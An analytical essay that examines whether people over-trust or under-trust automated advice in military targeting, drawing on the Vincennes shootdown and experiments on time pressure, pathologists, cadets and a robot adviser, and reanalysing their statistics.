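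Crowe called the failure of the airliner's crew to monitor the civil frequency and reply "significantly negligent". UPI reports that the crew knew of a company instruction to monitor it at all times. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) describes the flight crew as properly qualified, with no sign that they were unfit to fly.

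The pilot was in fact making a routine position report by radio to Bandar Abbas at about 10.24, as the missiles were leaving the ship. ICAO found that the Vincennes could not hear such conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*. The conversations would have been good evidence because they did not depend on the ship's sensors or on anyone in its control room.

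### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

CSET writes that Aegis "identified" the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. Kahn and colleagues cite CSET for the stronger claim that the crew rejected the system's correct identification, and use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. CSET's source for the civilian identification is a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. The investigation supports the claim that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but not the claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian.

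The tapes recorded the aircraft's position, course, speed, rising altitude and Mode III code. These data did not show that it was an airliner, because fighters can also send Mode III. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this remained a matter for human judgement. CSET describes Aegis as assigning identities such as friend, unknown or hostile by preset rules, which is a much cruder task than recognising an Airbus.

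An operator who selected the track could see its current altitude and IFF code on a small readout at his console. The large screens in front of Rogers showed its position, course and speed, but could not show altitude as it changed. Investigators could not recover what Rogers and his air-defence adviser had selected on their own displays, so they know what information was available to the two men but not what the men looked at.

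Crew members entered the aircraft's identity themselves. One operator entered "unknown–assumed enemy" and another entered "F-14". Anyone who then looked at the large screen would have seen a sophisticated computer displaying "F-14", though it was only repeating what the operator had typed.

The crew thus received no machine advice that the track was civilian, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. The best evidence that it was algorithm aversion is Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But the crew could ignore accurate measurements without distrusting the machine that made them. The adviser told investigators that he had reacted to reports from people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them.

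The case is also a poor example of automation bias in the usual sense, because Aegis did not recommend shooting. The identification supervisor did make something like a commission error when he accepted a reading on one device while the main system showed only Mode III. But the device had probably received a genuine reply, and his mistake was to attribute it to the wrong aircraft.

### Many people, one mistake

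Five people could have stopped the engagement: the identification supervisor, the operator compiling the air picture, the air-defence adviser, Rogers himself and the admiral at headquarters aboard another ship. But their checks weren't independent. The adviser accepted the operators' reports without looking at his own readout, according to Crist, and Rogers accepted the adviser's.

The admiral approved the plan to fire, on condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not verify the ship's reports. Fogarty wrote that the admiral agreed partly because he had confidence in Rogers and in the capability of Aegis. Trust in the machine may have done the most harm at this point, because Aegis's reputation added credibility to an identification that the system had not made.

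The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, saw a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, and two of them took it for a routine flight. They said they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because he doubted that F-14s could do much against ships. His judgement shows that a person could reach the right answer from similar data, but it doesn't prove that his crew were more careful, because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft wasn't heading for him.

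Approval by a person therefore protects civilians only if that person has evidence that could change the decision and enough time and attention to use it. In defending Rogers, Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "assumed hostile", and that Rogers had every right to treat it as part of the attack until someone proved otherwise. Under that rule, an airliner that didn't answer had almost no way to avoid being treated as hostile. A correct altitude reading might have made Rogers hesitate, but it could not have proved that the aircraft was civilian.

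Removing the people might not have saved the flight either. A computer using the data on the tapes would not have mistaken the airliner's climb for a descent, but the aircraft would still have been approaching two warships at about six miles a minute without answering radio warnings. Whether the computer fired would have depended on rules that people had written in advance.

A rule that requires a second person's approval can also fail because someone ignores it. When Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, the air-defence operator classified the airliner as a threat, got no answer from his coordination centre, and fired even though procedure forbade it, according to the Iranian report quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*. That finding does not attribute the shootdown to reliance on automation.

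### A number on the wrong screen

Blaming the Vincennes's crew for ignoring plain data would be unfair if the display made the data hard to use. The screens that the senior officers shared did not show altitude. To check it, Rogers or his adviser had to look down from the map and find a number on a smaller readout. The readout gave only the present altitude, so to see whether the aircraft was climbing, they had to remember an earlier figure or wait for the next one. Both men were also following the gunboats, and the adviser had to speak to headquarters by radio.

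The query device had a worse flaw. After an operator selected an approaching aircraft, the device checked for replies from where the aircraft had been, unless he kept moving the gate by hand. He could reasonably expect it to follow the aircraft.

Crist was less forgiving and issued the adviser a letter of censure. He thought a quick look at the adviser's readout would have exposed the error. Crist has a point, because even one reading of 12,000 feet would have cast doubt on reports of a rapid descent. Crowe disagreed with the censure, arguing that officers in combat can't double-check every report, and the secretary of defence had it withdrawn. But Crowe did want the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He had visited a mock-up of the control room and thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

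Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screen and making the IFF gate follow the selected track. He also wanted crews to practise with target drones that flew like airliners and transmitted the proper codes, close to simulated enemies. Such an exercise would test whether crews hold their fire as well as whether they hit the target.

He and Crist also asked for research on stress in modern warships. The Navy later set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which examined the Vincennes case and developed a decision-support system. CSET notes that the programme's work pointed to causes other than automation bias, including the design of the Aegis interface and how it interacted with framing errors and confirmation bias. In a framing error, people's first description of a situation shapes how they interpret everything after it. Confirmation bias is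 the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Both are consistent with this case, in which the aircraft was first classed as an assumed enemy.

CSET does not report how much the new displays improved decisions. A fair test would give crews the same scenarios with the old and new displays and include both attackers and airliners.

### Can the Army and Navy be compared?

CSET uses the Vincennes and the Patriot losses to argue that organisations can build automation bias into their habits. Aegis has much the same automatic functions as Patriot, including the ability to fire by itself unless someone stops it. CSET concludes that the Army used Patriot with "a bias towards the system" and the Navy used Aegis with "a bias towards the human".

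The evidence on the Army is fairly strong. Its 2002 guidance, which preceded the shootdowns, made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and Hawley's review found that training consisted largely of rote drills. For the Navy, CSET notes that several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. It also quotes a Navy training manual warning that IFF equipment may malfunction and telling crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply.

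But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The Navy may have written the warning because of the shootdown, so it can't establish how the crew had learned to treat Aegis. The manual also tells crews who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply to assume that the contact is an enemy. People still make the decision under that rule, but it increases the danger to airliners.

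The accidents add little to the comparison between Patriot and Aegis. CSET bases its case on two fatal Patriot engagements and one by Aegis. Three accidents can't be split more evenly between two systems, so this is the closest result that even two equally safe systems could produce. Neither service has published how many doubtful tracks its crews faced. The crews' jobs also differed, since Patriot crews were waiting for ballistic missiles while the Vincennes crew was fighting boats and watching aircraft near a busy civil airport.

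These objections do not refute CSET's conclusion that organisations can use similar machines in different ways and that neither way removes the risk. CSET does not claim that the Navy's approach is safer. To find out which approach catches more errors, the services could train comparable crews under each and test them on the same simulated mixture of fighters, missiles, airliners and false tracks.

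## Does time pressure make people rely on the machine more?

The crew that shot down the Navy F/A-18 seem to have had only seconds. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, but he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. With more time they might have caught their mistakes, but nobody can rerun those engagements to find out. Experimenters can give one group a short deadline and another a long one, then compare how often each follows a machine's advice.

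There are good reasons to expect reviewers to rely more on the software when time is short. A reviewer with 12 minutes can watch the video of a suspected rocket launcher, while one with 30 seconds may only have time to read the software's label. Hurrying also takes up attention, so even a reviewer who opens the video is less likely to question the label when the footage shows people unloading sacks.

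But a hurried person may also stop using the machine. Opening a window, reading a recommendation and comparing it with the video takes time. If the reviewer already thinks the vehicle is a lorry, acting on that impression is quicker than consulting the software. Time pressure would then replace some of the machine's errors with the reviewer's own.

"Relying more" can mean consulting the machine more often, following its advice more often, or following its wrong advice more often. A deadline can raise one of these and lower another, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between experiments.

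### Redirecting missiles and finding targets

Mary Cummings studied how operators redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight when an urgent target appears and they have to choose which missile to send. Recommendations that ranked the options sped up decisions and did no harm when they were right. But people made more wrong choices when the ranking conflicted with other information, and the next prototype left the ranking out.

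Participants worked with paper prototypes, so the study is only a rough guide to how operators would behave at a real console. It also compared different displays, not different deadlines, so it shows that a ranking can mislead people in an urgent task but not that the urgency made them easier to mislead.

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) also varied the aid, not the time allowed. Eighteen people chose which friendly units should engage which enemy targets in a simulated command post. One aid only organised the information, and three others recommended engagements. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. People decided faster with reliable advice than without an aid. When the 80 per cent aids made a mistake, accuracy fell further with any of the three that recommended engagements than with the one that did not. At 60 per cent, mistakes by either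 kind of aid lowered accuracy. Sarter and Schroeder had found much the same with pilots, whose performance suffered more from wrong commands than from wrong descriptions.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, participants matched missiles to missions with the help of software, and the experimenters tightened the time requirements towards the end. Participants then used the automation significantly more often, but their strategies for solving the problem did not change significantly. More use does not necessarily mean more trust, since a planner might ask the software for five plans in order to compare them. Because the pressure came late in the task, practice or tiredness could also explain some of the increase.

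*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice and Keller, 2009) provides more direct evidence that time pressure increases reliance. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid that was either highly reliable or much less so. Those with less time depended on the aid more. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, because people with enough time tended to ignore its advice and did worse than the aid would have done alone. With the unreliable aid, time pressure hurt performance. Later work suggested that time pressure helps only when the target is difficult to find.

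In that experiment, a deadline reduced algorithm aversion but did not eliminate it. Suppose an aid is right on 95 images out of 100 and a person is right on 85. She gets 85 right if she overrules the aid whenever they disagree, and 95 if she has no time to overrule it. If the aid is right on only 70, the same deadline lowers her score from 85 to 70. These figures are illustrative and count every error equally, but a commander would not give missing a launcher the same weight as bombing a clinic.

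### Searching luggage against the clock

Airport screeners, like image analysts, look for a rare dangerous object in a cluttered picture while a queue builds up. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had people uncover each simulated X-ray image as they searched it, which showed how much they had inspected without relying on their own reports. Under high time pressure, people uncovered less of the images that contained no target. They were also more likely to miss dangerous items, even with an automated aid.

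In 2022, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey ran two experiments in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Some people had a highly reliable aid, some had a less reliable one, and some had none. When the advice came before people inspected the image themselves, the shorter limit lowered performance with or without an aid, but when it came afterwards, the shorter limit lowered performance only for people without an aid.

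*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites these experiments as evidence that people rely on automation less when time is short. The performance results are at least consistent with that, since people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone at either speed, so they were not simply letting it decide. Rice and Keller's participants, however, came close to letting the aid decide when they were hurried, and they performed better as a result when the aid was reliable.

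### Thirty seconds with a chatbot

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in The Stanford Daily, reports that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it, and applies this figure to military targeting. The figure, which is easy to misread, comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School paper.

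Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the intuitive wrong answer to the rest.

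In the second of three experiments, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone also had one puzzle without the chatbot. The rejection rates below cover only puzzles where people consulted the chatbot.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Rejected its wrong answers (catch rate) | 25.4% | 27.7% |
| Rejected its correct answers (false rejection rate) | 19.7% | 32.6% |
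| Answered correctly without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The deadline barely changed the catch rate. The false rejection rate rose more, by 13 percentage points, but the difference between the two changes was not statistically significant. Some of those rejections may not have been deliberate. Shaw and Nave counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a person who saw the correct answer but ran out of time to type it may have been counted as rejecting it.

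The tripling comes from a separate analysis that pools all three experiments and covers only the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under the deadline, the share of these cases in which people overrode the chatbot and got the puzzle right fell from about 18 per cent to 6.2 per cent. The share in which they overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong rose from about 6 per cent to 13.8 per cent. By subtraction, the share in which they followed the wrong answer rose from about 76 per cent to 80 per cent.

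The published odds compare following the wrong answer with overriding it successfully, and leave out the failed overrides:

without the deadline: 76 ÷ 18 ≈ 4.2

with the deadline: 80 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 12.9

The second figure is about three times the first, almost entirely because the divisor shrank. The estimate is also imprecise. Shaw and Nave's statistical model gives a ratio of 3.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are compatible with almost no effect or with a very large one. (The 80 per cent here is higher than the 72.3 per cent that the table implies, perhaps because the two analyses treat timeouts differently.)

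A failed override, in which the reviewer rejects the software's wrong answer but reaches another wrong answer herself, still prevents the wrong strike if she only has to accept or reject. If the software labels a lorry a "launcher" and she rejects the strike because she thinks it is a fuel tanker, she is wrong about the lorry, but the men unloading flour from it survive. When every rejection of a wrong answer counts as a catch, the catch rate in the pooled analysis fell only from about 24 per cent to 20 under time pressure. Failed overrides matter more when the reviewer has to supply her own answer. If she rejects the software's estimate of five people in an apartment block and hurriedly writes down eight when there are 40, the strike may still go ahead on a bad number.

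Gupta also reports that people followed the wrong AI about three-quarters of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the intuitive one, which some people would have given without help. The first experiment, which had 359 participants and no deadline, offers a better measure because it included a control group without the chatbot. That group solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Bad advice therefore lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points, averaged over people who consulted the chatbot and people who did not.

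Following the chatbot under the deadline wasn't a bad policy, because it was right about half the time, while hurried people without it solved only about a third of the puzzles. They couldn't have known this, since nobody told them the chatbot's accuracy or which of their answers were correct. But someone who cannot solve a problem in 30 seconds may do best to accept advice from a mediocre source, and an experimenter who looks only at cases where the advice was wrong would call that automation bias.

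### Ten seconds with a tissue sample

The participants in the study by Rosbach and colleagues were closer to strike reviewers because they were professionals doing a version of their own job. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. They judged 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

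The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias as cases in which an expert was right alone, then switched to a wrong answer in line with wrong AI advice. An estimate of the share of tumour cells was "right" if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share. Experts made such switches in 19 of 280 judgements without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about 7 per cent each. This is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it does not mean that experts caught 93 per cent of the AI's errors.

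The mistakes looked worse under time pressure, averaging 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. But there were few mistakes, and their size varied widely. By a rough calculation that treats the cases as independent, a gap this large would arise nearly one time in five if the countdown made no difference.

A separate measure used nearly all the judgements to estimate how far each expert moved towards the AI:

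reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Suppose an analyst first thinks 20 people are in a building, the software estimates 40, and she settles on 30. Her reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 would mean she kept her own figure, and 1 would mean she adopted the software's. The pathologists averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise (p = 0.017). Those with more experience relied on the AI less.

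The formula can indicate reliance when there is none. If the analyst ignores the software but her second estimate happens to be 24 instead of 20, her score is 4 ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.2. The pathologists had made their "own" estimates two weeks earlier, so some of the change was probably ordinary inconsistency. If hurried estimates vary more, the score would rise under the countdown even if people trusted the AI no more than before.

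A score of 0.54 isn't obviously too high. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people should generally give independent, well-meant advice about half the weight in a decision, but typically give it only about 30 per cent. The bigger problem was that the pathologists still relied on the AI when it was wrong, although less heavily.

### Why the results differ

The luggage experiments suggest that it matters whether people inspect the X-ray before they see the advice. Those who inspect it first have their own judgement to compare with the advice, and in that case the shorter time limit did not measurably worsen the performance of people with an aid. The pathologists had also judged each image first, but two weeks earlier, and few could have remembered their original estimates. In practice, they saw the AI's estimate while forming their own. The same is true of reviewers using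 most targeting software, because the map already shows a label when they first look at it.

The puzzle-solvers had to type a question and read a reply, which used up part of their 30 seconds, and they consulted the chatbot slightly less often under the deadline. A strike reviewer saves no time by ignoring a label, because it is already on her screen.

Checking the label takes time, but a shorter deadline may make no difference until it leaves too little time for a particular check. A reviewer whose time is cut from 12 minutes to 2.4 can still watch a two-minute video, but if she has only one minute, she can't watch all of it, however sceptical she is. An experiment comparing two deadlines could therefore find no effect if both allow the check or neither does, and a large effect if only one does.

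A deadline can also leave people too little time to think about evidence they can already see. The puzzle-solvers had everything they needed in the question itself. Under time pressure, they were about as willing to reject a wrong answer but much worse at working out the right one. In the luggage task, by contrast, people looked at less of the picture. A strike reviewer faces both problems, since she has to open the video and then realise that sacks don't fit the software's account of the vehicle. A faster display would help her see the video but wouldn't help her recognise the mismatch.

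Whether relying more on the aid is a mistake depends on the aid's accuracy, as Rice and Keller showed with two aids. A hurried reviewer rarely knows how accurate her aid is. The Air Force's DASH tools, which had different tasks, varied widely in the share of their recommendations that were valid, so a habit that suits one tool could be dangerous with another.

Harmful reliance is therefore most likely when the advice is on the screen from the start and there is too little time left for the check that would expose an error. High-tempo strike review can meet both conditions. A shorter deadline doesn't necessarily cause more deaths, however, because a reviewer who never opens the video isn't affected by losing the time to watch it.

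### A countdown is not a shift

The earlier illustration of review time assumed that haste would halve the catch rate, from 80 per cent to 40. None of these experiments found a fall that large. The puzzle-solvers' catch rate hardly changed, and wrong advice overturned the same number of pathologists' judgements with time pressure as without it. But the puzzle-solvers caught only about a quarter of the chatbot's errors even with unlimited time, so their catch rate had much less room to fall than a careful reviewer's would.

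None of the experiments reproduced the way time runs short in a strike cell, either. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, rather than from a time limit on each one. With a queue, unlike a countdown, a reviewer can choose how to divide her time. If she has 100 proposals, she can spend ten minutes on a doubtful one and take the time from 20 others, which is sensible if she has chosen the right proposal to doubt. She can also fall behind, but then she has to explain the growing queue to a superior.

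No published experiment seems to have tested trained reviewers over long shifts of high-volume strike review, with most proposals correct and a few planted errors that would kill civilians. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, often enough to keep an attentive person suspicious. Reviewers who have already approved 200 good proposals that day may respond differently to a deadline, and they will also be tired. The experiments lasted for a few puzzles or a few dozen images, too short to show whether people learn to work quickly without losing accuracy or gradually stop checking.

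Comparing reviewers at slower and faster paces would take many reviewer-days because realistic errors are rare. Suppose four reviewers share 200 proposals a day and 2 per cent are wrong. Each reviewer would see one error a day, so experimenters would need 50 reviewer-days to observe 50 errors. At 1,000 proposals a day, each reviewer would see five errors, and ten reviewer-days would be enough. The slower condition therefore takes more reviewer-days to measure, but experimenters need it as a baseline to tell how many missed errors the faster pace adds.

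## Do soldiers trust AI strike advice too much or too little?

Few experiments have tested how soldiers respond to AI advice about targets, and their results seem to conflict. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human analysts. American cadets changed their minds about equally often whether the advice came from software or humans. In a simulated drone war, people reversed most of their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, although the robot's answers were random.

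To tell whether reviewers trust software too much or too little, an experimenter has to know which proposals were wrong.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare*, by the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, the political scientist Michael Gross and the cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July 2026. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

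*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, an early outline of the project from the University of Haifa, left the answer open. Participants would assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either AI or human analysts. They might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer the analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable for its errors.

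*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on intelligence from human analysts than from AI, especially when collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated this gap, while the abstract says only that explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI. The team found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

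Shereshevsky's essay gives the direction of these effects but no approval rates. The size of the effects matters because most strikes would still go ahead if approval fell from 90 per cent to 85, but reviewers would be rejecting most proposals if it fell to 30. Neither the essay nor the abstract mentions a limit on time or on the number of proposals.

The gap could also have closed because participants approved more of the software's strikes once they saw its sources, or because they approved fewer of the analysts' strikes once they saw how thin the evidence was. The first change would put people living near a target at greater risk, while the second would reduce their risk.

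According to a reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post, approval in the study was higher among participants who were male, politically conservative or vengeful towards the adversary. If this second-hand summary is accurate, the outcome depends on who reviews the strike as well as on the source of the intelligence.

### What approval rates leave out

Comparing approvals by source shows how much the source affects reviewers' decisions, but not how many wrong proposals they catch. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are right and 10 are wrong. Reviewers approve 90 of the 100 when they think a human analyst made them, and 80 when the same proposals carry the software's name. The table shows two ways this could happen.

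| | Right strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst | 81 | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| Software, if reviewers look harder | 77 | 3 | 70% | 14% |
| Software, if reviewers are merely reluctant | 71 | 9 | 10% | 21% |

In the second row, distrust of the software leads reviewers to open the video, and they stop six more wrong strikes and four more right ones. In the third row, they stop ten more right strikes and no additional wrong ones. An experimenter who recorded only approvals would see the same ten-point drop in both cases and might call both algorithm aversion.

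The comparison also uses trust in the human analyst as the standard, and that trust may be excessive. If only half of the proposals were right, a reviewer who approved 90% of those from analysts and 80% of those from software would be too trusting of both. A person can show automation bias while trusting the machine slightly less than a colleague. So if the finding of no automation bias rests on the comparison between sources, it shows that participants didn't defer to the software more than to the analyst, but not that they caught the software's errors.

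Lower trust in the software may also have been reasonable. A reviewer might believe that analysts are right 90 per cent of the time and the software 85 per cent. She might want to be 80 per cent sure before approving a strike on a launcher alone in the desert, and 88 per cent sure if the launcher is beside an apartment block. She would then approve either source's proposal in the desert, but only the analysts' proposal beside the apartment block. She has treated both sources consistently, yet the gap in approvals appears only where civilians are at risk, which is similar to the pattern among the Israeli participants. Calling this aversion would require evidence that the software deserved as much confidence as the analysts.

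Even so, the study is a serious problem for the common claim that people will defer to AI recommendations until human judgement becomes a rubber stamp. Shereshevsky notes that legal and ethical scholars often assume this, and often without evidence. If participants had deferred to advice because it carried the software's name, the gap should have been in the opposite direction. They knew they were in a study, though, and may have been more careful about civilians than they would be at work.

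Being cautious about software need not mean fewer strikes either. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If reviewers approved 90 per cent of the analysts' targets, the force would strike 90 a year. If aversion to the software led them to approve only 10 per cent of its targets, the force would still strike about 1,800 a year.

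### West Point cadets and 10 seconds

Kahn and colleagues knew which advice was wrong because every picture in their experiment had a correct answer. 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in May 2025. They decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy by comparing the wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of either ten or seven seconds. The last five rounds were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

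After giving a first answer, a cadet usually saw a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They described the source as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether the advice was right. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it.

Two members of the team, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, had given the same task in 2022 to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The team compared the cadets with the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

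In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. A separate statistical model covers only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It predicts that cadets would switch to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of these rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

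By either calculation, wrong advice misled cadets about half as often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their model gives little support for exposure to AI as an explanation. Cadets scored higher on knowledge of AI and experience with it, but neither that background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

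Other differences between the groups could matter. The cadets were all at one American institution, and 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a small course bonus, so the keener ones may have been more likely to volunteer. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. People who doubt their own answers have more reason to accept advice. In the statistical model, practice scores didn't predict errors, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

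The three-year gap between the surveys is another weakness, since most of the public had probably never used a chatbot in 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft from its wings doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is a good answer for the identification task, but people's willingness to accept an AI's advice may have changed.

Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the source of the advice was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training, whereas the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). A summary table in the same paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the differences are more reliable than the percentages themselves. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' sensitivity to the description as a sign of well-founded trust, which it would be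 in a unit where testing reports are honest. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description gave cadets no useful information about it. An officer who responds to such descriptions in the same way could be misled by a contractor's marketing.

The cadets responded almost equally to advice from an AI and from a human analyst, changing 6.5 per cent of their answers for the AI and 6.1 per cent for the analyst. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

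### Why 45 per cent aversion looks too high

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The trial counts suggest that much of the reported aversion results from how they coded the trials.

The reported percentages seem to be based on nearly every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds. Half were in the easier set and 44 per cent had AI advice, so about 519 rounds should have been both. The reported percentages for cadets are based on 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, and the reported total is 1,592.

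If the advice was right half the time, cadets received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds. The published count of "aversion" is 229, which would mean they rejected 89 per cent of the AI's correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who did well in practice. More likely, the count is too high because the study defined following advice as switching to match it. A cadet who answered "enemy", heard "enemy" from the AI and kept that answer seems to have been counted as rejecting good advice.

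A rough correction is possible if cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice.

| | AI was right (258 rounds) | AI was wrong (258 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the advice | 199 | 59 |
| First answer differed and the cadet switched | 29 | 20 |
| First answer differed and the cadet kept it | 30 | 179 |

On these figures, cadets rejected 30 of 258 correct recommendations, a false rejection rate of 12 per cent instead of 89 per cent. They rejected 179 of 258 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 69 per cent. The test rounds were harder than practice, so the cadets' first answers may have been less accurate. If only 65 per cent of those answers were right, the false rejection rate would be 24 per cent and the catch rate 57 per cent.

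The same estimate doesn't work for the public. If 52 per cent of their first answers were right, wrong advice would have persuaded them more often than right advice did, so they probably did better in the test than in practice.

The corrected table also shows that a reviewer can make the same mistake as the software without deferring to it, a danger that neither label covers. In 59 of the 79 rounds where a wrong recommendation got through, the cadet had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. If the software calls a lorry a launcher because of its long, flat roof, a reviewer may do so for the same reason, and her agreement will look like independent confirmation.

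Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The counts suggest a larger problem with their claim that cadets are as averse to good advice as civilians, and the data need recoding before anyone relies on that claim. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, because it rests on people who clearly changed a right answer to a wrong one after the AI recommended it.

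### A robot that guessed

People deferred to the machine far more in two simulated drone campaigns. In the first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people watched eight grey images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either standing in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed. The participant could change the identification before deciding whether to fire a missile.

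The robot disagreed with participants half the time, at random. The experimenters had reminded participants that mistakes could cause children to suffer and die. Participants could think for as long as they liked, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right.

People reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent. Those figures imply that people gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones in those rounds, so they had some sense of when they were wrong, but not nearly enough. Over all 12 rounds, including those where the robot agreed, the implied catch rate is about 34 per cent and the false rejection rate about 9 per cent.

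Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. The symbol had disappeared, so they could check the robot's answer only against their memory, and their initial confidence averaged 55 out of 100. Initial confidence was 66 among those who kept their answer after a disagreement and 49 among those who switched. If a person expects to be right 72 per cent of the time and believes that her adviser does better, switching is sensible. The robot had described itself as fallible, but participants rated it as intelligent, and those who rated it highest switched most often.

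Their main mistake was therefore to overestimate the robot, and they saw no results during the experiment that could have corrected them. Strike reviewers seldom see such results either.

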